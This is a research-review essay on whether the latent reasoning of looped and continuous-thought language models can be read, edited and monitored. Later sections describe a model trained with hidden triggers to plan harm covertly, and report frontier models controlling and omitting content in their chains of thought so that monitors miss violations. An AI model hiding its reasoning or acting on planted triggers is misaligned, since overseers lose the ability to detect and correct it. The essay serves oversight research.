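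Ouro's developers trained it for four loops, so its behaviour in loop 100 matters little in practice. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro for six loops and counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first. By this standard, 10–19% of tokens settled in Ouro-1.4B and 93–96% in Ouro-2.6B. The drift that Blayney and colleagues found may therefore be much weaker in the larger model, though steps can shrink this much without the state nearing a fixed point.

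Developers have some control over whether a model settles. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models in which a single number, $\rho$, controls how much of the previous state carries over:

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\, s_t + Be + R(s_t, e)$$

Here $e$ is the embedded input, $B$ is a learned matrix and $R$ contains the rest of the block's computation. If we ignore $R$, each loop multiplies a disturbance by $\rho$, so with $\rho = 0.25$ about a thousandth of it remains after five loops, and with $\rho = 1$ it doesn't shrink. The researchers trained these models on at most 16 loops and ran them for 128. With $\rho = 0.25$ the attention profile stayed the same, while with $\rho = 1$ it drifted and the model's predictions got worse.

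### What settling leaves unexplained

These results are good evidence that the models behave regularly, but any block that has reached a fixed point will repeat itself, whatever it did beforehand. A circuit explanation would also have to identify what information the components read, what they compute from it and how the result affects the answer.

In Huginn, much of the computation that needs explaining happens before the state settles. Blayney and colleagues trained probes to answer multiple-choice science questions from its hidden states, and the probes' accuracy rose over about the first ten loops before levelling off. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Huginn's top prediction was already final after one loop for only 33% of the tokens in its answers, and that this share took 8 to 11 of 16 loops to reach 90%. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026), a study of how to store attention keys and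 values more compactly, found that both converge over the loops, with the values taking longer. Researchers who traced a circuit in loop 15 would therefore learn little about how the model found most of its answers.

Regular behaviour can still help an overseer who doesn't know the circuit. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained a classifier to predict from Huginn's sequence of states whether its answer would be correct. The classifier scored an AUC of nearly 1.0 on school arithmetic and about 0.8 on Python programming. A monitor could use it to flag doubtful answers, but not to find out what had gone wrong.

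The states of a few tokens never settle, and may keep circling or moving steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens with no system prompt, and in 0.14% with a long prompt telling it to act as a thoughtful assistant. With the long prompt, 2.8% of the questions contained at least one such token. The exact rates depend on how the researchers defined settling, but the increase suggests that a prompt can affect whether a token's state settles.

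### One set of readout maps for Huginn

A stronger test of the one-circuit argument is whether a tool built for one loop works in another. Wang and Reid ran this test with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the remaining layers would transform a hidden state and lists the words the state makes more likely. They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer and fitted maps from the state at each point to the states at the ends of later loops.

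In Huginn, the researchers compared maps to the end of loop 8 with maps to the end of loop 12. Maps that started the same number of layers before their target had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When they misaligned the maps by one loop, the similarity fell to 0.43. So one set of maps can serve many loops, with a separate map for each distance from the target. In Ouro, aligned maps from different loops had an average similarity of 0.885, and the similarity between the third and fourth loops was 0.988.

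This saves researchers from fitting new maps for every loop, which is a benefit of weight tying, but it is weaker evidence of a shared circuit. By loops 8 and 12, many of Huginn's states have nearly settled, and a block has the same Jacobian whenever it receives the same state. Each map is also an average over a thousand passages, so two loops could have the same average effect but process a particular question differently.

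The similarity also depends on which effect researchers measure. When Wang and Reid fitted Ouro's maps to the final output instead of the end of each loop, maps for the same layer in different loops were no more alike than maps for different layers (0.676 against an overall average of 0.711). A layer's effect on the answer therefore depends on which loop it runs in, even though its weights are the same in every loop.

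The maps don't always combine across loops either. For a single passage, if one stretch of computation has the Jacobian $J_1$ and the next has $J_2$, their joint effect is $J_2J_1$. But the lens uses averages, and in general

$$\mathbb{E}[J_2J_1] \ne \mathbb{E}[J_2]\,\mathbb{E}[J_1]$$

In Huginn, the combined maps had a similarity of 0.25 to 0.84 with maps fitted directly over the whole distance. So even if researchers know the average effect of each of two stretches of loops, they can't reliably calculate the average effect of both together. Combining maps worked much better in Ouro, where the similarity was 0.94 or higher.

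### How far a reading reaches in Huginn

A map in Huginn is useful only for states within about two loops of its target. Across more loops, the effect of a small change varies too much from text to text, so the average over many texts carries little information.

Wang and Reid show this with the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" was the top word in loops 2 and 3 when read through the map to loop 4, in loop 7 through the map to loop 8, and in loops 14 and 15 through the map to loop 16. Each map covered only a short stretch, but together they showed that "Tokyo" remained readable from loop 2 or 3 onwards.

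Huginn seems to rely on the embedded input it receives again in every loop, rather than storing the answer early and carrying it through the remaining loops. When Wang and Reid cut off this input from loop 8 onwards, the answer's median rank among possible words went from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to around 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they instead replaced the input with one from a prompt that differed by a single word, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those where they made the replacement as late as loop 12.

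So Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the question, and its state carries information forward for only about two loops. An explanation of its circuit has to include how the repeated input drives the computation. An overseer who finds the same concept in ten consecutive loops may be seeing the model recompute it, and shouldn't count these as ten reasoning steps or ten independent pieces of evidence about what the model is doing.

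### Why Ouro has to find Italy again

Ouro receives its input only once, and its developers trained it to predict the next word after every loop. Wang and Reid traced a concept through its loops using the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In loop 1, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "shoe". In loop 2, it showed "Italy", which doesn't appear in the prompt, and "Italy" was still readable in loops 3 and 4.

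The researchers then used a fitted map to carry the state from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3. They had checked that both states represented Italy, but they could not recover Italy from the mapped state. Maps within a single loop did preserve the concept.

Their explanation is that Ouro converts its state into a form close to a word at the end of each loop, because its training rewards a good prediction there. The next loop has to convert the state back before it can continue, and a linear map can't reproduce that conversion because it is nonlinear. Blayney and colleagues found a similar pattern in Ouro-1.4B. In later loops, vocabulary projection became less accurate in the early layers, then recovered towards the end.

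This affects how researchers have to edit Ouro. If they replace "Italy" with "Japan", the model should give Japan's currency. Wang and Reid made 192 swaps like this and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

| Loops in which they made the edit | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

In failed edits to loop 2, the later loops often undid the change. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2 but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Edits to loop 4, which no later loop could undo, failed because the original answer was already in first place and was hard to displace. An edit made in every remaining loop did about as well as the same kind of edit in Qwen3.6-27B, where it succeeded 42% of the time.

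Ablation in a single loop can be misleading for the same reason. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction from loop 2, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best reconstructed each state, only six stayed correct. Removing ten random directions left at least 87% of answers correct. The later loops can evidently restore one missing concept but not a wider set, so the first test alone would have made loop 2 look unimportant.

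### Changing a word and adding a new one

Edits to Huginn have a different limit, in that their success depends on which loops are edited. Wang and Reid edited three stretches of loops, the last just before the output. Swapping a concept in the last stretch alone gave the same results as swapping it in all three, while swapping it in the second stretch alone succeeded 3% of the time. How well an edit worked also depended on whether the model was already computing something related to it.

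Wang and Reid swapped in a different concept when Huginn was about to name one, and the new concept was among the model's five most likely words in 124 of 126 trials. But when they injected a concept Huginn wasn't already computing and asked it to report what it was thinking about, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100. Qwen also failed this test, despite being much larger, while Ouro ranked the injected concept first in 31% of trials.

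Wang and Reid suggest that Ouro succeeds because its developers trained it to produce words after every loop. This explanation fits the results, but the models also differ in size, training data and architecture, and the study includes only one pretrained checkpoint of each. Training otherwise similar models with and without producing words after every loop would be a better test.

The 98% figure is weak evidence about edits to reasoning, because it measures changes to a word the model was about to produce. In a harder test, an edit had to change an intermediate concept and thereby the answer. Edits succeeded 38% of the time in Ouro but only 13% in Huginn. Huginn could answer only 44% of those questions without any edit, so its low score is partly due to weak reasoning.

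With or without loops, the lens also misses information that isn't currently affecting the output, because it is built from a state's effects on the output. When Wang and Reid asked the three models to bring a concept to mind, the lens was no more likely to show that concept than a comparison concept in any of them. The models may not have represented the concept, or they may have represented it without using it. An overseer looking for a plan that a model would act on later would face the same uncertainty.

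### Two readouts that disagreed

An earlier study, *Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found that vocabulary projection and the coda lens gave very different readings of the same Huginn states, and that the pattern recurred in every loop. After the fourth layer of the repeated block, projection gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse" on arithmetic problems, while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, projection often gave digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification".

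Blayney and colleagues found that each layer settles at a different point, which helps explain this, because a readout suited to one layer may not suit the next. The fourth layer may also differ because its output has to serve both the next loop and the coda. The Jacobian lens addresses this problem by fitting a separate map for each layer. It recovers "Tokyo", which suggests that the earlier disagreement came partly from the tools.

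It doesn't overturn the study's main conclusion that Huginn shows little sign of reasoning in steps. The researchers looked at 67 problems, such as 2 × 3 + 1, that Huginn answered correctly. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result (6 in this example) should have become prominent before the answer (7). Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops, with the answer ahead. "Tokyo" is also an answer, so reading it doesn't reveal the step from sushi to Japan.

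Ouro and Huginn can be compared more directly on a question about the currency of the boot-shaped country before 2002. Ouro answered "the Italian lira", and Wang and Reid found that signs of "Italy" grew stronger with each loop, while signs of "euro" peaked in loop 2 and then declined. Huginn wrongly answered that it was the euro, and "Italy" was almost entirely absent from its states. The lens helps explain this mistake, but it provides no evidence that Huginn had a chain of steps to read. Wang and Reid did not repeat the earlier study's arithmetic test with their lens.

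### Same attention heads, different lookups

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that determine which earlier positions it draws information from. If each head had a different role in each loop, researchers would have to study every loop separately. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this in eight looped models by describing each head with eight statistics about where it attends. They then calculated a ratio comparing how much each head's statistics changed between loops with how much the statistics differed between heads. A ratio of 0 would mean that a head's role was fixed, and 1 that it had no stable identity. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, with the highest in Ouro-1.4B, and in every model the heads kept their identities more consistently than expected by chance.

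This supports the one-circuit argument, but the researchers examined only the last layer of each repeated block. A head can also keep its general role while looking up something different. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) found evidence of this in Ouro. They gave the model lists of facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then asked for the colour in Bob's box. After one loop, Ouro-2.6B answered 65% of these two-fact questions correctly, although it could answer nearly all questions that required only one fact. After three loops, it answered 99.5% of the two-fact questions correctly.

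An attention head compares its query vector with the keys at earlier positions to determine how much to attend to each. Mu and Wang selected questions that the model got wrong after loop 1 but right after loop 3. They took the loop 3 queries at the last position of the prompt and inserted them into loop 1, at the same layers and heads. This corrected 97% of the errors in Ouro-2.6B and 90% in Ouro-1.4B, compared with 21% and 24% when the queries came from a different question.

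To find out what the queries carried, the researchers inserted them into another list in which Bob had a different box. Both models most often answered with the colour that the new list gave for his old box (45% to 48% of answers). They gave the colour from the original question in only 8% to 13%. So the queries often seem to direct the model to a particular box instead of carrying the answer. But in Ouro-2.6B, about a third of the answers instead matched the position of the original colour in the list.

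Wu and colleagues had to train special maps to redirect their small looped models. Ouro's queries change between loops without such maps, so the same weights do different lookups depending on what earlier loops computed. This could still be one circuit, applied first to Bob and then to his box. Mu and Wang can't confirm that, because they changed the queries in every layer and head at once and didn't locate where the model computes which box Bob has.

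The effect was much weaker on questions about real passages of text. In Ouro-2.6B, the late queries corrected 34% of errors, compared with 19% for queries taken from another question, and in Ouro-1.4B they made almost no difference. Mu and Wang also found no clear sign that the queries carried the intermediate concept on these passages.

### Weights that differ slightly between loops

Everything so far assumes that each loop uses exactly the same weights. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, found that relaxing this can improve a model. They trained models in which each loop adds a small correction of its own to a shared weight matrix $W$. In the simplest version, loop $\ell$ uses

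$$W^{(\ell)} = W + B_\ell A_\ell$$

The matrices $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$ are narrow, so the correction responds to at most eight directions in the input and changes the output along at most eight. The benefit was marginal with two loops but clear with four or eight. In models with 300 million parameters, the corrections and their variants increased the number of non-embedding parameters by only 1.1% to 4.3%.

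Researchers could still study the shared weights first and then examine how each correction changes them. But they could no longer assume that a circuit found in one loop would work the same way in another, because a small correction might be enough to redirect an attention head. The version that worked best lets each loop combine the corrections from all the loops, which makes the differences between loops harder to separate. If developers adopt this design because it improves performance, they will lose part of the guarantee that the one-circuit argument depends on.

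### Which claims hold for which models

The table gives a verdict on each of the previous section's three claims about loops.

| Model | Same weights | Same circuit | One step per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | yes, in the four repeated layers | plausible in late loops, unproven in early ones | little evidence |
| Retrofitted Llama and Parcae | yes, in the repeated layers | attention repeats, but no circuit is known | not shown |
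| Ouro | yes, in all layers | similar stages in each loop, but different lookups | contradicted by several examples |
| Ekbote and colleagues' models with corrections | only in part | not tested | not tested |

For Ouro, the third claim fails because the amount of progress per loop varies with the question. When Wang and Reid asked it for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top word after loop 1. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of loop 2, but the full answer didn't settle until loop 4. Olszowiec and colleagues found that for most tokens in Ouro's answers, the top word after loop 1 was also the final one, so the later loops usually just made the model more confident in that word.

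Neither model meets all the conditions of the one-circuit argument. Huginn's repeated block has only four layers, and the same readout maps work across its later loops, but researchers have found few intermediate steps in it. Ouro represents intermediate concepts such as Italy more clearly, but its block is as deep as many ordinary language models.

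## Would latent states stay legible in larger models and under training pressure?

Ouro's intermediate concepts are easier to read than Huginn's, perhaps because Ouro's developers trained it to predict a word after every loop. Coconut and CODI, whose latent thoughts are the most readable so far, also learned from text, in their case written solutions. Both are small, and nobody had trained them to hide anything. A more capable latent reasoner trained differently might be much harder to read.

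### What written solutions do to latent thoughts

Coconut's training replaces a step such as "10 × 3 = 30" with latent thoughts, but the model still has to write the later step "30 + 40 = 70", which is easier if the latent thoughts contain 30. CODI learns to match the hidden state of a model that has just written the whole solution. Both methods therefore encourage a model to compute the intermediate results that a person would write down. Both also start from a pretrained language model, and vocabulary projection uses that model's output step.

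A developer could leave out the written solutions and reward only correct answers, or build latent reasoning into the model from the start of pretraining. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary projection may not work on models pretrained with latent reasoning, because their latent states would be less closely tied to natural language.

Huginn is the closest to that case among the models in earlier sections. It learned to loop while learning to predict text, and its training didn't require a readable state after each loop. Its states show few intermediate steps, but that may only be because it doesn't work in steps, so comparing it with Coconut can't isolate the effect of written solutions. The Sokoban network learned without any text, and researchers still explained much of what it does, though they had to find out by experiment what each channel represented. Latent states could therefore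 be understandable without a link to text, but an overseer would lose the quick first reading that vocabulary projection provides.

Keeping written solutions in the training data might preserve that link, but for problems that few people can solve, those solutions would probably come from a model that reasons in text. A legible latent reasoner would then depend on a good text reasoner, and it might copy that model's omissions. Training on written solutions could also make a latent reasoner less likely to find methods that are hard to put into words, and finding such methods is one reason to build one.

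### A model ten times larger

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied their forward-chaining method, which decodes a step and then tests it by editing the question, to models of two sizes. When they moved from GPT-2 small to a Llama model with about ten times as many parameters, the share of problems with a verified solution fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but changed by no more than 8 points for CODI.

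The accuracy of the same models on arithmetic, in percent, suggests why.

| Training method | GPT-2 small | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 16.8 | 30.1 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| Write out the steps | 41.6 | 59.4 |

Coconut's lead over the model that answers immediately shrank from 16 points to 6, while CODI's stayed at about 25. The larger Coconut model may therefore show fewer steps because it does less of its reasoning in latent thoughts. (Part of each lead comes from training on worked solutions, as the three-mode experiment showed.) Dilgren and Wiegreffe's training of Coconut may also have gone badly, since their result on Llama was almost ten points below the 45.3% that CODI's developers had reported for it.

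CODI is the more encouraging case, because its accuracy rose by 14 points and its steps stayed about as easy to verify. But its latent thoughts became less sharply defined. In a vocabulary projection, the ten best-matching tokens typically account for at least 90% of the probability in the other three models, while CODI on Llama needs about 5,000 tokens to reach 90%. The highest-ranked number was still usually the right one to test, but an overseer who didn't know to look for a number would have far more candidates to consider.

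Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards. Some methods may even work better in larger models. When Anthropic's researchers swapped concepts inside Claude models, the swaps worked more often in Sonnet and Opus than in the smaller Haiku. But those models reason in text, so this doesn't show that latent thoughts would also become easier to edit as models grow.

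### Detecting planted misalignment

Arithmetic is a convenient test because everyone agrees on the steps, but an overseer would usually care more about whether a model is considering deception or harm. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) built a small latent reasoner to study this. The training data were short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral action. For each story, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning. The immoral reasoning considered deception and harmful options, but it could end in either action.

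Ramjee then trained GPT-2 small with Coconut's method and added two artificial trigger tokens, T and O. T "arms" the model, which should then reason immorally but still act morally. O triggers harmful behaviour, but only in an armed model. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's chosen action to be moral on 1,000 new stories.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
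|---|---|---|---|
| none | moral | moral | 94.2% |
| T | immoral | moral | 91.7% |
| O | moral | moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | immoral | immoral | 12.4% |

With this design, Ramjee could identify armed runs without interpreting any vectors, because adding O to an armed run makes the model act immorally. The harder task was to detect an armed run from its latent thoughts alone, when its output looked normal.

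Ramjee trained a linear probe on each of the six latent thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only O, for which the model acts differently. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only T from prompts with no trigger, for which the model acts nearly the same. On this second test, accuracy was 89.4% at the first latent thought, 78.3% at the third and 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee concludes that the model plans harm early and then suppresses it, and recommends that monitors concentrate on early latent thoughts.

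A simpler explanation is that the probe detected only a trace of T. Such a probe would succeed at both comparisons, because each is between prompts with T and prompts without it. It would also become less accurate at later thoughts if they contained less information about the prompt and more about the answer. Ramjee kept O the same within each comparison so that the probe couldn't rely on it, but the probe could still have relied on T.

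Testing two more triggers could separate the explanations. One would appear in training but have no effect on reasoning or behaviour. The other would enable the immoral behaviour but not be used to train the probe. A probe that detected immoral reasoning should respond to the second but not the first. Decoding the latent thoughts would also help. By the end of training they had replaced all five written steps, so the model may have learned to choose the immoral action when both triggers are present, without considering deception at all.

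Detection worked on new stories and on runs with harmless outputs, but Ramjee didn't test it on new triggers. Ramjee also notes that it may not work for larger models, other latent architectures or misalignment that nobody planted.

Even a probe with 89.4% accuracy could produce too many false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 is armed and the probe misclassifies 10.6% of both armed and harmless runs. In 100,000 runs, it would catch about 89 of the 100 armed ones and flag about 10,600 harmless ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the armed runs.

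Outside an experiment like this, nobody would have labelled examples of the misalignment they were worried about. One alternative is to train a translator to predict the prompt from the latent thoughts that followed it. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, explains why this could fail. A model asked for secure code might intend to write it faithfully or to deceive the user. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a perfect translator would give the same output for both.

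### Written reasoning has become less informative

The case for latent reasoning also depends on what happens to written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models could do little to control their written reasoning when asked. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning probably can't use it to mislead a monitor.

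Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) paired ordinary questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought, then gave the correct answer.

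OpenAI also tested whether a second model could work out what Astra had done by reading its chain of thought, for example whether a hint had changed its answer. The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. The score is TPR multiplied by TNR, so a monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. According to OpenAI, most of the overall drop occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when researchers compared longer chains of equal length.

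In two sets of tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. Changing the prompt shifted its answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the change. Hint experiments have also shown this kind of omission.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The question about the masked official required recall, so the model could answer it without writing anything relevant. When a task is too hard to do silently, the reasoning apparently still has to appear in the text. But the range of tasks Astra can do silently has grown. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cited in the system card, suggest that these tasks may now be about ten times as long, measured by the time they take a person.

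Later evidence mostly points the same way. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations committed by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain the result. The chain of thought may have contained persuasive excuses, or two models from the same family may share blind spots.

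That result is an exception to OpenAI's other findings. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had found that monitoring written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and the Astra tests on ordinary tasks support this. Written reasoning can still mislead a monitor in some settings, which is a reason to compare the monitor's judgements with and without it.

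### Will text degrade anyway?

The LessWrong post that favours latent reasoning predicts that text will turn into unreadable "neuralese". Astra's chains of thought have instead become shorter and easier for the model to control. Where text is missing, an overseer has to read the hidden states between the remaining words, and with a latent reasoner they would have to read hidden states at every step.

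Kahn quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that any growing difficulty in monitoring written reasoning would arise "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The study Pachocki co-authored only partly supports this, because it links silent reasoning to some architectural changes as well as to better text prediction. Understanding AI suggests that these changes may include OpenAI's recent one, which lets models compute for longer before writing each token. OpenAI is confident that architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its text, but it reports that this control grew along with the ability to reason silently. Architecture could therefore still have contributed indirectly, by improving silent reasoning.

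Bakker and colleagues provide some evidence that the decline is reversible. In Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the proposed remedy is an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought $C$ for being informative about the model's output $Y$. The measure is mutual information:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain. The researchers tried this objective on three models whose text they had deliberately made harder to monitor, in one case by training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The objective doesn't guarantee honest reasons, because a chain that states the output but gives a false motive for it is still informative. But the results show that developers can make models easier to monitor without giving up written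 reasoning.

Inc. Russia, a business publication that covered OpenAI's study, reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought weren't better at evading monitors, which is another reason for caution about the trend. Control and silent reasoning are indirect measures of monitorability, and Pachocki and co-authors call them imperfect.

### Would the causes spare hidden states?

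If written reasoning does become less legible, latent reasoning gains an advantage only if its own states stay legible under the same conditions. A model that can solve a problem in one pass probably has less need for intermediate steps, whether written or latent. Coconut's puzzle results already show this for latent steps, since the model produces all six vectors but can answer just as well without them. A fixed number of latent thoughts may therefore look like a complete record even when the important computation happened while the model was reading the question.

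Training on outcomes is also likely to affect hidden states. The LessWrong author hopes it won't, but a latent reasoner uses the same parameters for its latent thoughts and its answer, and the gradient from the answer can pass through every latent thought. Training can adjust all 768 numbers in each of GPT-2's vectors towards whatever improves the answer. The model learned the meanings of words from a large body of human writing, which may limit how far its use of them can drift. Latent thoughts have no comparable limit once training no longer includes written solutions.

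Latent reasoning is better protected than written reasoning against direct training pressure on its content. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing this down. The developer can't penalise the same intention in a latent state without first building a detector for it, and training against that detector can make it less accurate. This protection wouldn't have prevented the decline in Astra, because OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the model's chain of thought.

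Developers also face pressure to cut costs. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company serving millions of requests has a reason to prefer the larger model with the short chain. Latent reasoning appeals to developers because it also saves computation, by using fewer steps. Developers who adopt it to save money may not want to spend the savings on interpreting the latent states.

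Researchers could test this directly by taking a CODI model with verifiable steps and continuing to train it on correct answers alone, without written solutions. They could repeat the forward-chaining test at intervals and compare the results with those of a text reasoner trained the same way. If CODI's verified steps disappeared while its accuracy rose, that would be strong evidence that its legibility depended on the written solutions.

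### Who can use each record

Almost anyone with a copy of a model's chain of thought can use it. A user may notice that the model misunderstood the request, an auditor can search thousands of chains of thought after an incident, and a cheaper model can check each one as it appears. The same monitor can usually read a new model's chain of thought straight away, although the monitor's accuracy may change.

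Latent thoughts are easy to store, since six of GPT-2's vectors take about 9 kilobytes at two bytes per number. But reading them with vocabulary projection requires the model's output matrix, and testing them causally requires the model itself. A probe fitted to one model may also fail on the next, since even two versions of CODI on Llama stored their results at different positions.

Once fitted, however, a probe takes little compute to run. A linear probe on one of GPT-2's latent thoughts multiplies 768 numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, while a text monitor may have to run a large language model over the whole record. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers has a "significant compute cost". Developers could therefore do better to use a probe for a known and frequent problem and read the text only in cases that need explanation. OpenAI is investigating monitors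 based on hidden states as an alternative to reading chains of thought.

Companies also restrict access to written reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had no access to Sol's chains of thought, so it had to use results from the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison for how often Astra mentioned being tested. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Companies have a commercial reason to keep the written steps secret, because competitors can train their own models on them.

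A company that won't share its model's written reasoning is unlikely to share the model's hidden states and the parameters needed to interpret them. It could run probes internally and publish the results, but outsiders would then have to trust both the company and its probe. With a published chain of thought, they can at least read it and judge for themselves.
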